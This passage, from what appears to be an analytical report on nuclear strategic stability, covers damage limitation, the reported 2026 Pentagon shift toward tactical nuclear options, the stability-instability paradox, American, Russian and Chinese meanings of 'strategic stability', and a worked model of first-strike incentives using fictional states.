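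In a 1985 interview quoted by Gavin, Wohlstetter said that the American strategic force "was not designed to deter an attack on the United States" but to deter or fight a war in Europe. The American promise to defend Europe also helped persuade West Germany not to build its own bomb. This partly explains why the United States kept buying weapons suited to counterforce, such as the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, after the 1972 treaties that were supposed to settle the balance.

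Supporters of damage limitation thought a lower chance of war was worth a higher risk of Soviet pre-emption. Whether they were right depends partly on how often crises lead to war. Suppose that one severe crisis in ten leads to a conventional war, and one such war in five leads to nuclear use, so the chance of nuclear use by this route is 2 percent per crisis. If the chance of a pre-emptive strike is another 0.5 percent, the total is 2.5 percent. Now suppose a damage-limiting force makes the rival more cautious, which halves the chance of war and cuts the 2 percent to 1. If the rival's fear also raises the chance of pre-emption from 0.5 percent to 2, the total rises to 3 percent.

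Deterrence helps only in crises that would otherwise have led to war, but the rival is afraid in every crisis, including the nine in ten that would have ended without fighting. The calculation also counts all nuclear use as equally bad. A state that fires its whole arsenal in a panic would kill far more people than one that fires a single weapon as a warning, and a damage-limiting strike that worked would save lives. An assessor should therefore estimate the likely deaths as well as the chance of nuclear use.

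The case for damage limitation weakens as the rival's arsenal grows. According to a newsletter from the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours nuclear reductions, American strategic forces will soon be too small to meet the traditional requirements for damage limitation as China adds weapons. A force that can destroy only half of a rival's missiles may still frighten the rival into firing early, but it would save few American cities.

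### Colby's case for limited options

The dispute took a new form in August 2026. Elbridge Colby, whose 2013 definition of stability allowed for limited nuclear use, now runs policy at the Pentagon. In March he told senators there would be no formal review of nuclear posture, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Instead, the Pentagon is reviewing its guidance for using nuclear weapons, and Colby has said the public will not see the result.

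On 5 August NBC News reported, citing five people familiar with the plans, that the new strategy would emphasise shorter-range "tactical" weapons for a regional war with China or Russia. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026) reprints part of the story. NBC also reported that the strategy would play down damage limitation. Colby's aim is therefore to make American nuclear threats believable without making rivals fear a disarming strike.

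Colby explained the reasoning that day at a Strategic Command conference in Omaha. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes the remarks most fully. Colby argued that large strategic strikes would cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about" or, more plausibly, that a president would refuse to order them. An adversary that used one small weapon in a regional war might therefore expect no nuclear reply. Colby wants options that match limited American stakes and have some chance of stopping the exchange before it escalates. Colby also came close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, saying that neither country can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

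Colby worries less about a surprise mass attack on the United States than about a local war in which someone uses a nuclear weapon and the fighting spreads. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* also reports his warning that one side might mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command and is helping lead the review, told reporters that more kinds of launcher would make an adversary less willing to use nuclear weapons in a region. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Correll names "ambiguity" about which weapons are present as one of the advantages.

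Advocates of nuclear superiority think limited options can't work alone. If the other side can answer each strike with a larger one, they argue, only an advantage in an all-out war will make it stop. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official under several presidents, made a similar objection to a 1961 memo by Schelling, which President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis. The memo proposed using nuclear weapons to show resolve rather than to destroy targets. Nitze replied that this could lead to a "mug's game" in which the United States fired three weapons, the Soviet Union six and the United States twelve, until one side decided to take the advantages of a first strike.

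Arms controllers welcome only part of the reported change. In *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, and that dropping it would remove the case for a larger American arsenal. But they oppose more tactical weapons, because nobody can guarantee that even the smallest nuclear exchange would stay limited. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defence secretary to abandon the plans. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that leaders may see smaller weapons as more "usable".

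Colby's own account of resolve raises a further difficulty. In the 2013 chapter, he argued that a defender could use a few nuclear weapons and expect the attacker to back down because the defender cared more. But in a May 2026 speech, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026), he argued that strategy can't assume resolve will favour the United States, and that in many plausible conflicts "the opposite may be true". If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, it may be readier to continue a limited exchange. Smaller weapons don't change which side would stop first, although they do make the first American shot more believable.

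The effect on stability in the narrow sense depends on what Russia and China can see, which includes the number of accurate missiles but not classified guidance. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably keep its damage-limiting capabilities against each country and merely postpone the problem of fighting both at once. New short-range launchers might add to Russian and Chinese fears if they could reach missile bases or command posts within minutes. The ambiguity that Correll values would make this worse, since a commander who can't tell whether a missile is conventional or nuclear may assume it's nuclear. A smaller weapon is stabilising only if it doesn't threaten the forces a rival needs to retaliate.

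### Violence under a nuclear stalemate

The stability-instability paradox goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who argued in 1965 that a conventional attack seems less likely to end in nuclear war when neither side can gain from a nuclear first strike. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, pressed a version of this worry on Washington in the late 1970s. Jervis, quoted in Acton's chapter in Colby and Gerson, went as far as saying that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence". But he doubted that arms control could ever work well enough to remove the danger of unintended escalation.

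Secure forces do not stop a losing defender from using a nuclear weapon, so an attacker still has reason for caution. The paradox is a stronger argument against a policy of never using nuclear weapons first than against hiding submarines or hardening silos. Stability still has a real drawback, because the defender's threat is somewhat less credible when the attacker can certainly retaliate.

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, sees the paradox at work in Ukraine. In *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2024), he calls it an "offensive nuclear umbrella". Russia attacks a neighbour and relies on Western fear of nuclear war to keep others from interfering. This is a plausible account of what Moscow wants, but Western governments have not stayed out. In August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, a Russian official was still citing American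 support for Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia as a reason not to hold nuclear talks. Fear of escalation can limit what outsiders do without stopping them from resisting the attacker.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and fought each other directly. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian forces struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over four days the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan attacked bases in India, before a ceasefire that evening.

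These events show that two nuclear-armed states can strike deep into each other's territory without using nuclear weapons, but not that a stable nuclear balance encouraged the fighting. India and Pakistan had fought over Kashmir long before either had the bomb, and Indian leaders faced strong public pressure to respond to the killings. It is also unclear whether the balance was stable. Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first and relies on that threat to offset India's larger army. India also hit a base at Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Whatever India intended, a strike there could make Pakistan's government fear for its ability to retaliate.

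The quick ceasefire doesn't settle the matter either. Both sides may have stopped because they feared nuclear escalation, which would mean they did not feel safe under a stalemate. Or each may have achieved its limited aims. To support the paradox, a historian would need evidence that leaders attacked because they thought nuclear use was very unlikely. It would also help to know whether leaders were more cautious when they believed one side's nuclear forces were vulnerable to attack.

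### More than two rivals

In *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021), Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, and Michaela Dodge argue that the Cold War idea of stability depended on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that the other side's leaders reason as Americans do. They object to classing weapons as stabilising or destabilising by their technical features, because the same missile can protect a border or support an attempt to redraw it. They say the United States has to deter Russia, China and North Korea at once, so it needs a range of threats suited to different leaders, including some that would count as destabilising under the older theory.

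Ford adds that stability favours states that like the existing order. Ford would define it broadly, as a situation in which no great power expects to gain by using armed force against another. A government that wants to change borders may then see stability as an obstacle. Gavin doubts that the concept ever explained much outside the American-Soviet rivalry. For decades China seemed fairly relaxed about facing two countries with far larger nuclear forces, although Wohlstetter's reasoning suggested it should have been alarmed.

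The objection is right about numerical equality, which can't be extended from two states to three. Suppose each of three rivals wants at least as many warheads as the other two combined. If the first has *a*, the second *b* and the third *c*, the first needs *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second needs *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding the two conditions gives *c* ≤ 0, so both can be met only if the third state has no warheads. Rivals who insist on this standard will keep building without ever reaching it.

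A state can have a secure second strike without an arsenal equal to its rivals'. If it has 300 silos and attackers need two warheads for each, one rival with 400 warheads can't cover them all, but two such rivals acting together can, with 200 warheads to spare. The extra 400 warheads make no difference to any submarines that nobody can find. Three states could all have survivable forces at once, although each would have to consider whether its rivals might share tracking data or attack together.

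This defence also answers much of the complaint about mirror-imaging. Whether a missile would survive an attack depends on its shelter, its movements and the attacker's weapons, not on its owner's goals. An ambitious leader has as much reason as a cautious one to worry about losing the force. Ford accepts that stability, however defined, should rest on calculations of interest that would persuade even a ruthless aggressor. Acton adds that stability matters most when a rival plans to fight a nuclear war, as Soviet planners did, because such a rival is more likely to pre-empt.

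Payne and Dodge make a stronger argument about what the surviving weapons can deter. An analyst cannot work out from the number of surviving weapons what damage a particular leader would consider unacceptable, or how much risk that leader would run for territory. Three-sided rivalries also create dangers that a separate assessment of each pair would miss. A missile force that the United States builds against China may also threaten Russian silos, and a state under attack may not know at once which rival fired. An assessor should check each pair of states, then repeat the check with two of them acting against the third.

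### What to record beside stability

Every assessment of weapons or warning systems should consider the effectiveness of deterrence, the conventional balance and the political stakes. The first is one of the other tests that Acton would apply to a nuclear policy. The table shows how an assessor might record all three for a proposed short-range nuclear missile in the western Pacific.

| What to record | Question | Possible entry for the missile |
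|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability in the narrow sense | Does it make either side fear losing its nuclear forces? | Worse if it can reach Chinese missile bases or command posts; otherwise little change |
| Effectiveness of deterrence | Which attack would it discourage, and why would the rival believe the threat? | May discourage limited Chinese nuclear use; less certain to discourage an invasion |
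| Conventional balance | Who would probably win without nuclear weapons, and could other forces do the job? | Less useful if conventional anti-ship missiles could stop an invasion fleet |
| Political stakes | Who cares more about the dispute, and can diplomacy reduce it? | Beijing may care more about Taiwan, so it may accept more risk |

These entries have no common unit, and combining them into a single score would hide important disagreements. Stability should count most when a severe crisis is plausible and one side could lose most of its nuclear forces by waiting. A system that makes those forces easier to find then needs a large, well-supported benefit elsewhere to justify it. When both sides have forces that would clearly survive an attack, a small improvement in accuracy gives neither side a new reason to fire, and the conventional balance or the political dispute may deserve more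 attention.

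## Checking what the other side means by the term

A rival will judge a new weapon by its own idea of what makes the relationship dangerous, and that idea may differ from the assessor's. The superpowers came closest to a common idea in June 1990, when Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*. They promised to seek agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". Much of the later argument over the term "strategic stability" is about what to add to that phrase.

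### What the 1990 statement asked of forces

The two presidents agreed to put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber and to give priority to weapons that are hard to destroy. They singled out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

For example, suppose each side has 100 missiles in separate silos, and an attacker assigns two warheads to each enemy silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can target only 50 silos by firing all 100 missiles, which leaves it with none against the victim's remaining 50. Striking first therefore helps the attacker when missiles carry ten warheads but hurts it when they carry one.

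The two governments also agreed to tell each other every year how they planned to change their forces. They promised further steps to prevent a war from starting through accident, miscalculation or "unexpected technological breakthrough". A sudden improvement in software that finds mobile missiles would count as such a breakthrough.

The weak point of the text was its call for "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses", because the presidents didn't say what was appropriate. Washington was still working on defences in space, while Moscow wanted to keep the limits of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In a June 2000 statement published by the State Department's International Information Programs office, the two governments were still promising to reinforce that treaty. The United States left it two years later. Russia responded the next day by renouncing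 START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the kind of measure the 1990 statement had favoured.

Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had not always reasoned this way. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling credits Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, with persuading them that missile defences went together with pre-emptive attack. They resisted the argument at first. When McNamara made it at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defence was moral and attack immoral. McNamara also told senators it was good news that the Soviet Union was making its forces harder to destroy, because Moscow would consider attacking only if it thought it was vulnerable to an American first strike.

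The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, but it kept the system the treaty allowed around Moscow and went on building heavy missiles that threatened American silos. A government might do this if it thought its vulnerability was unavoidable but not desirable. The evidence is not conclusive, since the United States also kept buying counterforce weapons while its officials praised stability.

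The two governments had used the term together as early as June 1979, in the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations*. They said that strengthening "strategic stability" was in both countries' interest, but did not define the term. They also promised to negotiate on a principle of equality, which Russia has kept in its usage longer than the 1990 wording.

### Troitskiy's case for going back to 1990

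Troitskiy (2021), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wanted Moscow and Washington to recommit to the 1990 definition. It gave negotiators clear guidance, and following it required sacrifices from both sides. The United States would have had to restrain its missile defences, and Russia would have had to give up multiple warheads that helped it retaliate against a stronger opponent. Troitskiy considers such sacrifices necessary for building trust, because each side learns very little from a promise that requires no sacrifice from the other.

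Officials in both countries have justified abandoning the definition by pointing to new non-nuclear weapons, new quarrels between the major powers and the growing number of nuclear states. Troitskiy replies that the governments asking for a wider term built many of the weapons they cite, and he thinks their real motives were fears about political regimes. Russian officials believed that nuclear threats protected them against Western attempts to overthrow their government, so they saw a promise to give up such threats as an attempt to "declaw the Russian bear". American officials wanted to keep a nuclear threat against governments they thought irrational. Troitskiy proposes dealing with these fears in a separate agreement on "bilateral stability", in which each side would assure the other that it was planning no surprise military, economic or political move.

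Separating the two subjects is sensible, but Troitskiy stretches the 1990 text by treating it as a promise to avoid nuclear brinkmanship. Bush and Gorbachev wrote about survivable forces and warheads per missile, and a government whose missiles are safe from attack can still threaten to fire them. The 1990 phrase is also too narrow, because it covers only a *nuclear* first strike and leaves out conventional missiles that can destroy silos. The Russian request for a wider definition has merit on this point, whatever its motive.

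### How Russian usage widened

McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name* compares Russian official documents with Warner's incentive sense of the term, which covers reasons to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine came close to that sense when it gave the armed forces the task of maintaining "strategic stability and the nuclear deterrence potential". Its list of military dangers included missile defences, weapons in space and precise non-nuclear weapons of strategic range.

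The same list included attempts to destabilise individual states and "undermine strategic stability". McDowell thinks this referred to the "colour revolutions", the uprisings of 2003 to 2005 in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan that weakened Russian influence there. The doctrine did not name them, so this is an inference. In 2011 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, went further at the United Nations by tying nuclear reductions to removing imbalances in conventional forces.

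The 2014 edition of the doctrine used "strategic stability" only once, and elsewhere replaced it with "global and regional stability". McDowell treats the two phrases as equivalent, because the old dangers reappeared under the new label. This reading works well for missile defence, which was in both editions, but is less convincing for the use of information technology against a state's sovereignty, which first appeared in 2014. The drafters may have changed the label to cover more. By 2016 Russia was insisting, in its official foreign policy concept, that further nuclear cuts take account of all factors affecting global strategic stability, "without exception".

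Such a list mixes fears about nuclear forces with other grievances. An assessor can separate them by asking whether each item could reduce the number of warheads that would get through in retaliation. Missile defence could, especially after a first strike. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its rival can intercept 20. If the state fires all 300, 280 get through, and the defence hardly matters. If a first strike has already destroyed 270, the same defence reduces the remaining 30 to 10. Precise conventional weapons also meet the test if they can reach silos, launchers or command posts, because they could carry out such a first strike.

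The conventional balance can matter because a state that is losing a conventional war may have a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Warner's incentive sense includes that reason, but Acton's definition does not. The colour revolutions concern the political order in neighbouring countries and do not make Russian missiles any less safe. "Without exception" is also a bargaining position, because a negotiator who insists on it can always find another factor to settle before any cuts begin.

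Russia and China combined most of these complaints on 8 May 2025 in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They objected first to alliances that expand towards the borders of other nuclear states, then to missiles based abroad that could carry out "decapitating and disarming strikes". They also condemned non-nuclear American allies for acquiring "kill chains" and "counterstrike capabilities", names that South Korea and Japan use for their own strike plans. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, and machine-assisted targeting is meant to shorten it.

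The two governments said they also feared that an attacker would hit their forces with precise conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, and then use air and missile defences to stop the "radically weakened" retaliation. This is close to the classic fear of a first strike. They therefore criticised Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system with interceptors on the ground and in orbit, for ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They accused the United States, without naming it in that passage, of seeking "absolute strategic security", and contrasted this with "equal and indivisible security" for all.

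An assessor should take the fear of a disarming strike seriously and still compare the statement with what its signatories do. In it, the two governments condemn the American practice of basing nuclear weapons on allies' territory, for instance, but Russia had announced two years earlier that it would put nuclear weapons in Belarus. The statement's only sentence on artificial intelligence calls for more cooperation on its military uses, mainly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The governments do not list AI among the threats to stability, although several of the weapons they do list depend on fast detection and tracking.

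### Balance and symmetry in Chinese usage

Chinese officials often pair stability with balance. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, quotes Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, who called "strategic balance and stability" a basic principle of arms control. Fu accused the United States of trying to remove the checks and balances between major powers and create a unipolar world. He was objecting to how power is distributed, which matters to Beijing even when nobody fears a nuclear attack.

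Experts disagree about whether the concept suits two countries with very unequal nuclear forces. It developed between superpowers whose arsenals became roughly equal. A smaller power that accepts it may worry about being asked to remain inferior, or to accept inspections that reveal where its small force is hidden. American policy has added to this worry. Perkovich notes that Washington offered China talks for years without showing interest in anything like parity or in significant limits on missile defence. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official whom Perkovich quotes, says that Russian and Chinese leaders see competing interests in stability where American experts see shared ones.

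Secure retaliation, however, doesn't require equal numbers. Perkovich expects each country to remain able to destroy the other's society and recommends that Washington openly acknowledge this mutual vulnerability. This concept of stability would favour the weaker side, because any attempt to take away that side's ability to retaliate would count as destabilising. But the weaker side has to believe that the stronger one accepts the concept, and neither government had defined "strategic stability" when Perkovich wrote. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (September 2026) still attributed the state of the nuclear relationship more to "widening perception gaps" than to deliberate strategy.

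Chinese negotiators have traditionally asked for more symmetry, through deep American and Russian cuts, before talks can start. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Fox News that when the United States asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask for an American cut of 2,000. This is Trump's paraphrase and may not match any formal offer. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also notes that President Xi's published remarks that day left out the usual demand for cuts first. An assessor should record the omission and check whether the demand returns in the next official text, because one omission does not establish a new policy.

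### The Beijing formula of May 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, explain that "strategic stability" first described a condition among nuclear powers, later took in crisis management and arms competition, and now covers the whole relationship between the two countries. Washington never fully embraced the "new model of major-country relations" that China proposed during the Obama years, but this time the Americans agreed to the Chinese wording. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this unexpected and thought each side probably understood the phrase differently.

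The official accounts support them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published on 14 May, divides stability into four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and "expectable peace". The foreign minister, Wang Yi, added detail the next day, saying "This is how China understands it", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, put the relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", a condition missing from both Chinese texts.

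The table compares the accounts and places each subject in one of Warner's three senses.

| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Warner's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | Fairness and reciprocity | Respect for each side's core interests, political system and right to development | Peaceful order |
| Trade | Boards of Trade and Investment as the "cornerstone"; 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion a year in farm goods | The same two boards; "generally balanced" results; mutual tariff cuts | Peaceful order |
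| Competition | No mention | Within proper limits, and never zero-sum | Peaceful order |
| Taiwan | No mention | The most important issue, which could lead to "clashes and even conflicts" | No war |
| War between the two countries | No mention | Unacceptable | No war |
| Military contacts | No mention | Better use of existing channels | Could serve the incentive sense |
| Other countries' nuclear weapons | None for Iran; a denuclearised North Korea | Negotiation over Iran; an exchange of views on Korea | None directly |
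| The two countries' own nuclear forces | No mention | No mention | Incentive sense, left empty |

The White House used the phrase in the peaceful-order sense and applied it mostly to commerce. China also used it in that sense, but its warning about war over Taiwan brings in the no-war sense. Neither government mentioned silos, submarines, missile defences or the fear of a first strike. A reader who concluded from headlines about "strategic stability" that the nuclear relationship had become safer would find no support in either text.

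Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, summed up the difference as Washington wanting managed trade and Beijing wanting managed competition. Hong (2026), in *Xi-Trump summit*, saw the Chinese formula as "regulated coexistence" between lasting rivals and expected Taiwan to be among its first tests. An American arms sale to Taiwan would breach the Chinese version of strategic stability even if both sides' nuclear forces stayed just as secure. A new American satellite network for tracking Chinese missile trucks could make China's nuclear forces much less secure without breaking any rule in the White House version.

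Six days after the Beijing talks, on 20 May, Xi and Putin used the term in its older sense. In a joint statement quoted by the Miami Herald, they said that Golden Dome "poses an obvious threat to strategic stability" because offensive and defensive weapons are connected. According to OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, China also backed a freeze on strategic weapons at the ceilings of New START, the American-Russian treaty that had expired in February. China gave up little by doing so, because those ceilings had never applied to it. Within a week, the Chinese government had used "strategic stability" for trade and Taiwan with one partner and for missile defence with another, so an assessor can't apply a single Chinese definition everywhere.

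The argument over the American condition continued through the summer. In July two Chinese commentators complained in *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, that "fairness" was an American code word for criticism of Chinese industrial policy and that "reciprocity" meant matching tariffs. They wrote that "whoever defines the concept often shapes the agenda" and argued that Washington could use these words to turn a broad framework into a series of trade demands.

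By September Beijing had adopted both "fairness" and "reciprocity" but redefined them, so the shared vocabulary may not have brought the two governments any closer in meaning. After Xi's visit to Washington, Wang Yi said the relationship would rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang said fairness ruled out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" and reciprocity meant that neither country stood above the other. "Respect" now came first and covered territorial integrity and core interests, which for Beijing include Taiwan.

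The formula has had some practical use. The two militaries held a meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry presents the meeting as a contribution to the new relationship. Talks like these could reduce the risk of a misread alarm. That risk matters for stability in the narrow sense, though the formula does not mention it.

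Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the term without defining it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The opening paragraph of *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) commits them to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". It is followed by points on the United Nations, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth and last point includes their agreement to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but does not use the term.

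### When rivals need a shared definition

Whether rivals need a shared definition of strategic stability depends on the remedy. A state can protect its own forces without one. The United States did so in the Cold War, and the result would have been much the same if Soviet leaders had rejected the whole theory. McNamara's remark to the senators shows that each side could even welcome the other's efforts to protect its forces.

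Two governments can't limit "destabilising" weapons if one means missiles with many warheads and the other means missile defences. The 1990 statement worked on warheads per missile, where it was specific, but its vagueness about defences left room for a later quarrel. For a smaller agreement, the common terms can be narrower. Two navies that promise to warn each other before test launches have to agree on what counts as a launch and how much notice to give, but they don't need to agree on a theory of stability.

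Different meanings can also determine whether talks happen. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, the Arms Control Association reports. Those transfers were a separate subject under a narrow definition of strategic stability, but part of the same relationship under the Chinese one. The United States made a similar connection when it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

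The assessor only needs to record the rival's meaning alongside their own, without merging the two. If Beijing calls an American system destabilising, the assessor should find out which Chinese forces the system could threaten and whether Beijing would still object if it threatened none. If Beijing would no longer object, that suggests a fear about survival, which engineers may be able to reduce by changing the system. If it would still object, the dispute is about Taiwan, alliances or status, and a technical change is unlikely to settle it.

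## Measuring the incentive to strike first

A government that fears for its missiles is guessing how many would survive an attack. An analyst can calculate this number, then work out how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before that government would gain by firing first.

Two fictional states, A and B, show how the calculation works. All the figures for them are invented.

### Counting the survivors

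B has 200 missiles with one warhead each. A hundred are in silos and 60 are on trucks, 40 of them dispersed and 20 in garrison. The other 40 are on four submarines, two at sea and two in port.

A attacks everything at once. It fires two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missile inside. A silo missile survives only if both warheads fail, so its chance of surviving is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A destroys everything in garrison or port, each dispersed launcher with probability 0.3, and each submarine at sea with probability 0.05.

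| Where B's missiles are | Missiles | Chance of surviving | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Dispersed launchers | 40 | 0.70 | 28 |
| Launchers in garrison | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarines at sea | 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Submarines in port | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 51 |

In general, the expected number of survivors is

S = N1 × s1 + N2 × s2 + …

where each N is the number of missiles in a group and each s is the chance that one of them survives. For a silo, s = (1 − k)^w, where k is the kill probability of one warhead and w is the number of warheads fired at it. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, builds the victim's retaliation in much the same way.

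The silos hold half of B's missiles but supply only four of the 51 survivors. The other 47 come from the 60 missiles that were moving or hidden. The first hundred warheads A fires at the silos destroy 80 missiles, and the second hundred destroy only 16 more. The example assumes that all 51 survivors reach A. In practice, B's leaders and communications would have to survive too, and some missiles would fail in flight.

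### When firing looks better than waiting

Let L1 be A's loss if it strikes first and L2 its loss if B does. Let p be the chance, as A's leaders see it, that B is about to attack. If A fires, it loses L1. If it waits, it loses L2 with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is p × L2. Firing first is the smaller expected loss only if

p > L1 / L2.

This ratio is A's threshold. When it is close to 1, A's leaders would have to be almost certain of an attack before firing made sense. When it is close to 0, a mild suspicion would be enough.

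The simplest way to measure the loss is to count arriving warheads. A is hit by 51 warheads if it strikes first and 200 if B does. A would therefore gain by firing if it put the chance that B was about to fire above a threshold of 51/200, or about 0.26.

If we measure harm by counting warheads, the two-hundredth counts as much as the first, although the first would probably hit the largest city and the last might hit rubble. Suppose instead that n warheads destroy a share 1 − exp(−n/25) of everything A values, so that each warhead destroys less than the one before. The first 25 warheads then destroy 63 percent, 51 destroy 87 percent, and 200 destroy nearly everything. The threshold is now about 0.87.

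Both calculations use the same forces and the same attack, and in both, striking first reduces the number of warheads that hit A by 149. This spares A three-quarters of the damage if damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, but only 13 percent if damage saturates, because the 51 warheads that still arrive are enough to ruin the country.

The number 25 therefore matters more than any of the kill probabilities. With 100 instead, the threshold falls to 0.46, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.27, almost the proportional answer. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) uses a curve of this kind with a constant of 1,000. Canavan's 2001 paper identifies the targets as airfields, ports and assets needed for recovery after an attack. There are many of these, and destroying one does little to reduce the value of the next. The constant would be much smaller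 for a government that cares mostly about its cities. The analyst has to judge what A's leaders most want to keep, and Canavan concedes that some of these preferences are "not known or knowable".

The figure for L2 is also based on the assumption that B would aim all 200 warheads at things A values. If B aimed half of them at A's missiles, only 100 would fall on the rest of the country. The proportional threshold would rise to 0.51, while the saturating one would barely change, at 0.89. An assessment should report the threshold under at least two damage curves, because a conclusion that holds under only one of them depends on the choice of curve.

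### How fear feeds on itself

The formula takes p as given, but p depends partly on what B thinks A will do. Suppose each side sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack for reasons unrelated to fear. Each also knows that the other may strike out of fright, and adds 0.8 of the other's estimate to its own. The first round raises the estimate from 5 percent to 9, the next to 12.2, and the series settles at 25 percent. In general,

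p = q / (1 − r),

where q is the unprovoked chance and r is how readily one side's fear turns into an attack. At r = 0.5 the estimate settles at 10 percent, and at 0.9 it reaches 50.

With r at 0.8, A's estimate of 0.25 is just below the proportional threshold of 0.26. If r rises to 0.85, the estimate becomes 0.33 and A has a reason to fire. Under the saturating curve, r would have to exceed 0.94 before A had a reason to fire. Vulnerable forces add to the danger by lowering the threshold and probably also by raising r. The multiplier describes people who may act from nerves, whereas in Schelling's version with two calm, well-informed householders, r would be zero until someone's threshold was passed.

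Canavan's 2001 paper reaches a related result without assuming that either side is nervous. Two identical sides each have 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, with two warheads on each survivable missile. Both sides then load more warheads onto their vulnerable missiles. Up to about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, neither side attacks. Beyond that point, whichever side gets the first chance to attack takes it, because it knows the other would attack if the chance passed to them. At five warheads, a side loses 0.33 on Canavan's scale if it strikes first and 0.74 if it is struck. The other side would gain only a little by attacking, but that is enough to give the side with the first chance a large reason to attack.

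In this model, uncertainty about who will be able to fire first discourages both sides from entering a confrontation. At five warheads per missile, neither side wants to enter one as long as each has between a 12 and an 88 percent chance of being able to fire first. Outside that range, one side is confident enough of firing first to want the confrontation. This result calls for caution because Canavan counts leaving the enemy unharmed as a loss of 0.38. A government that placed no value on harming its rival would not count peace as a loss and would be much harder to tempt into a confrontation.

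### Kent and Thaler's index

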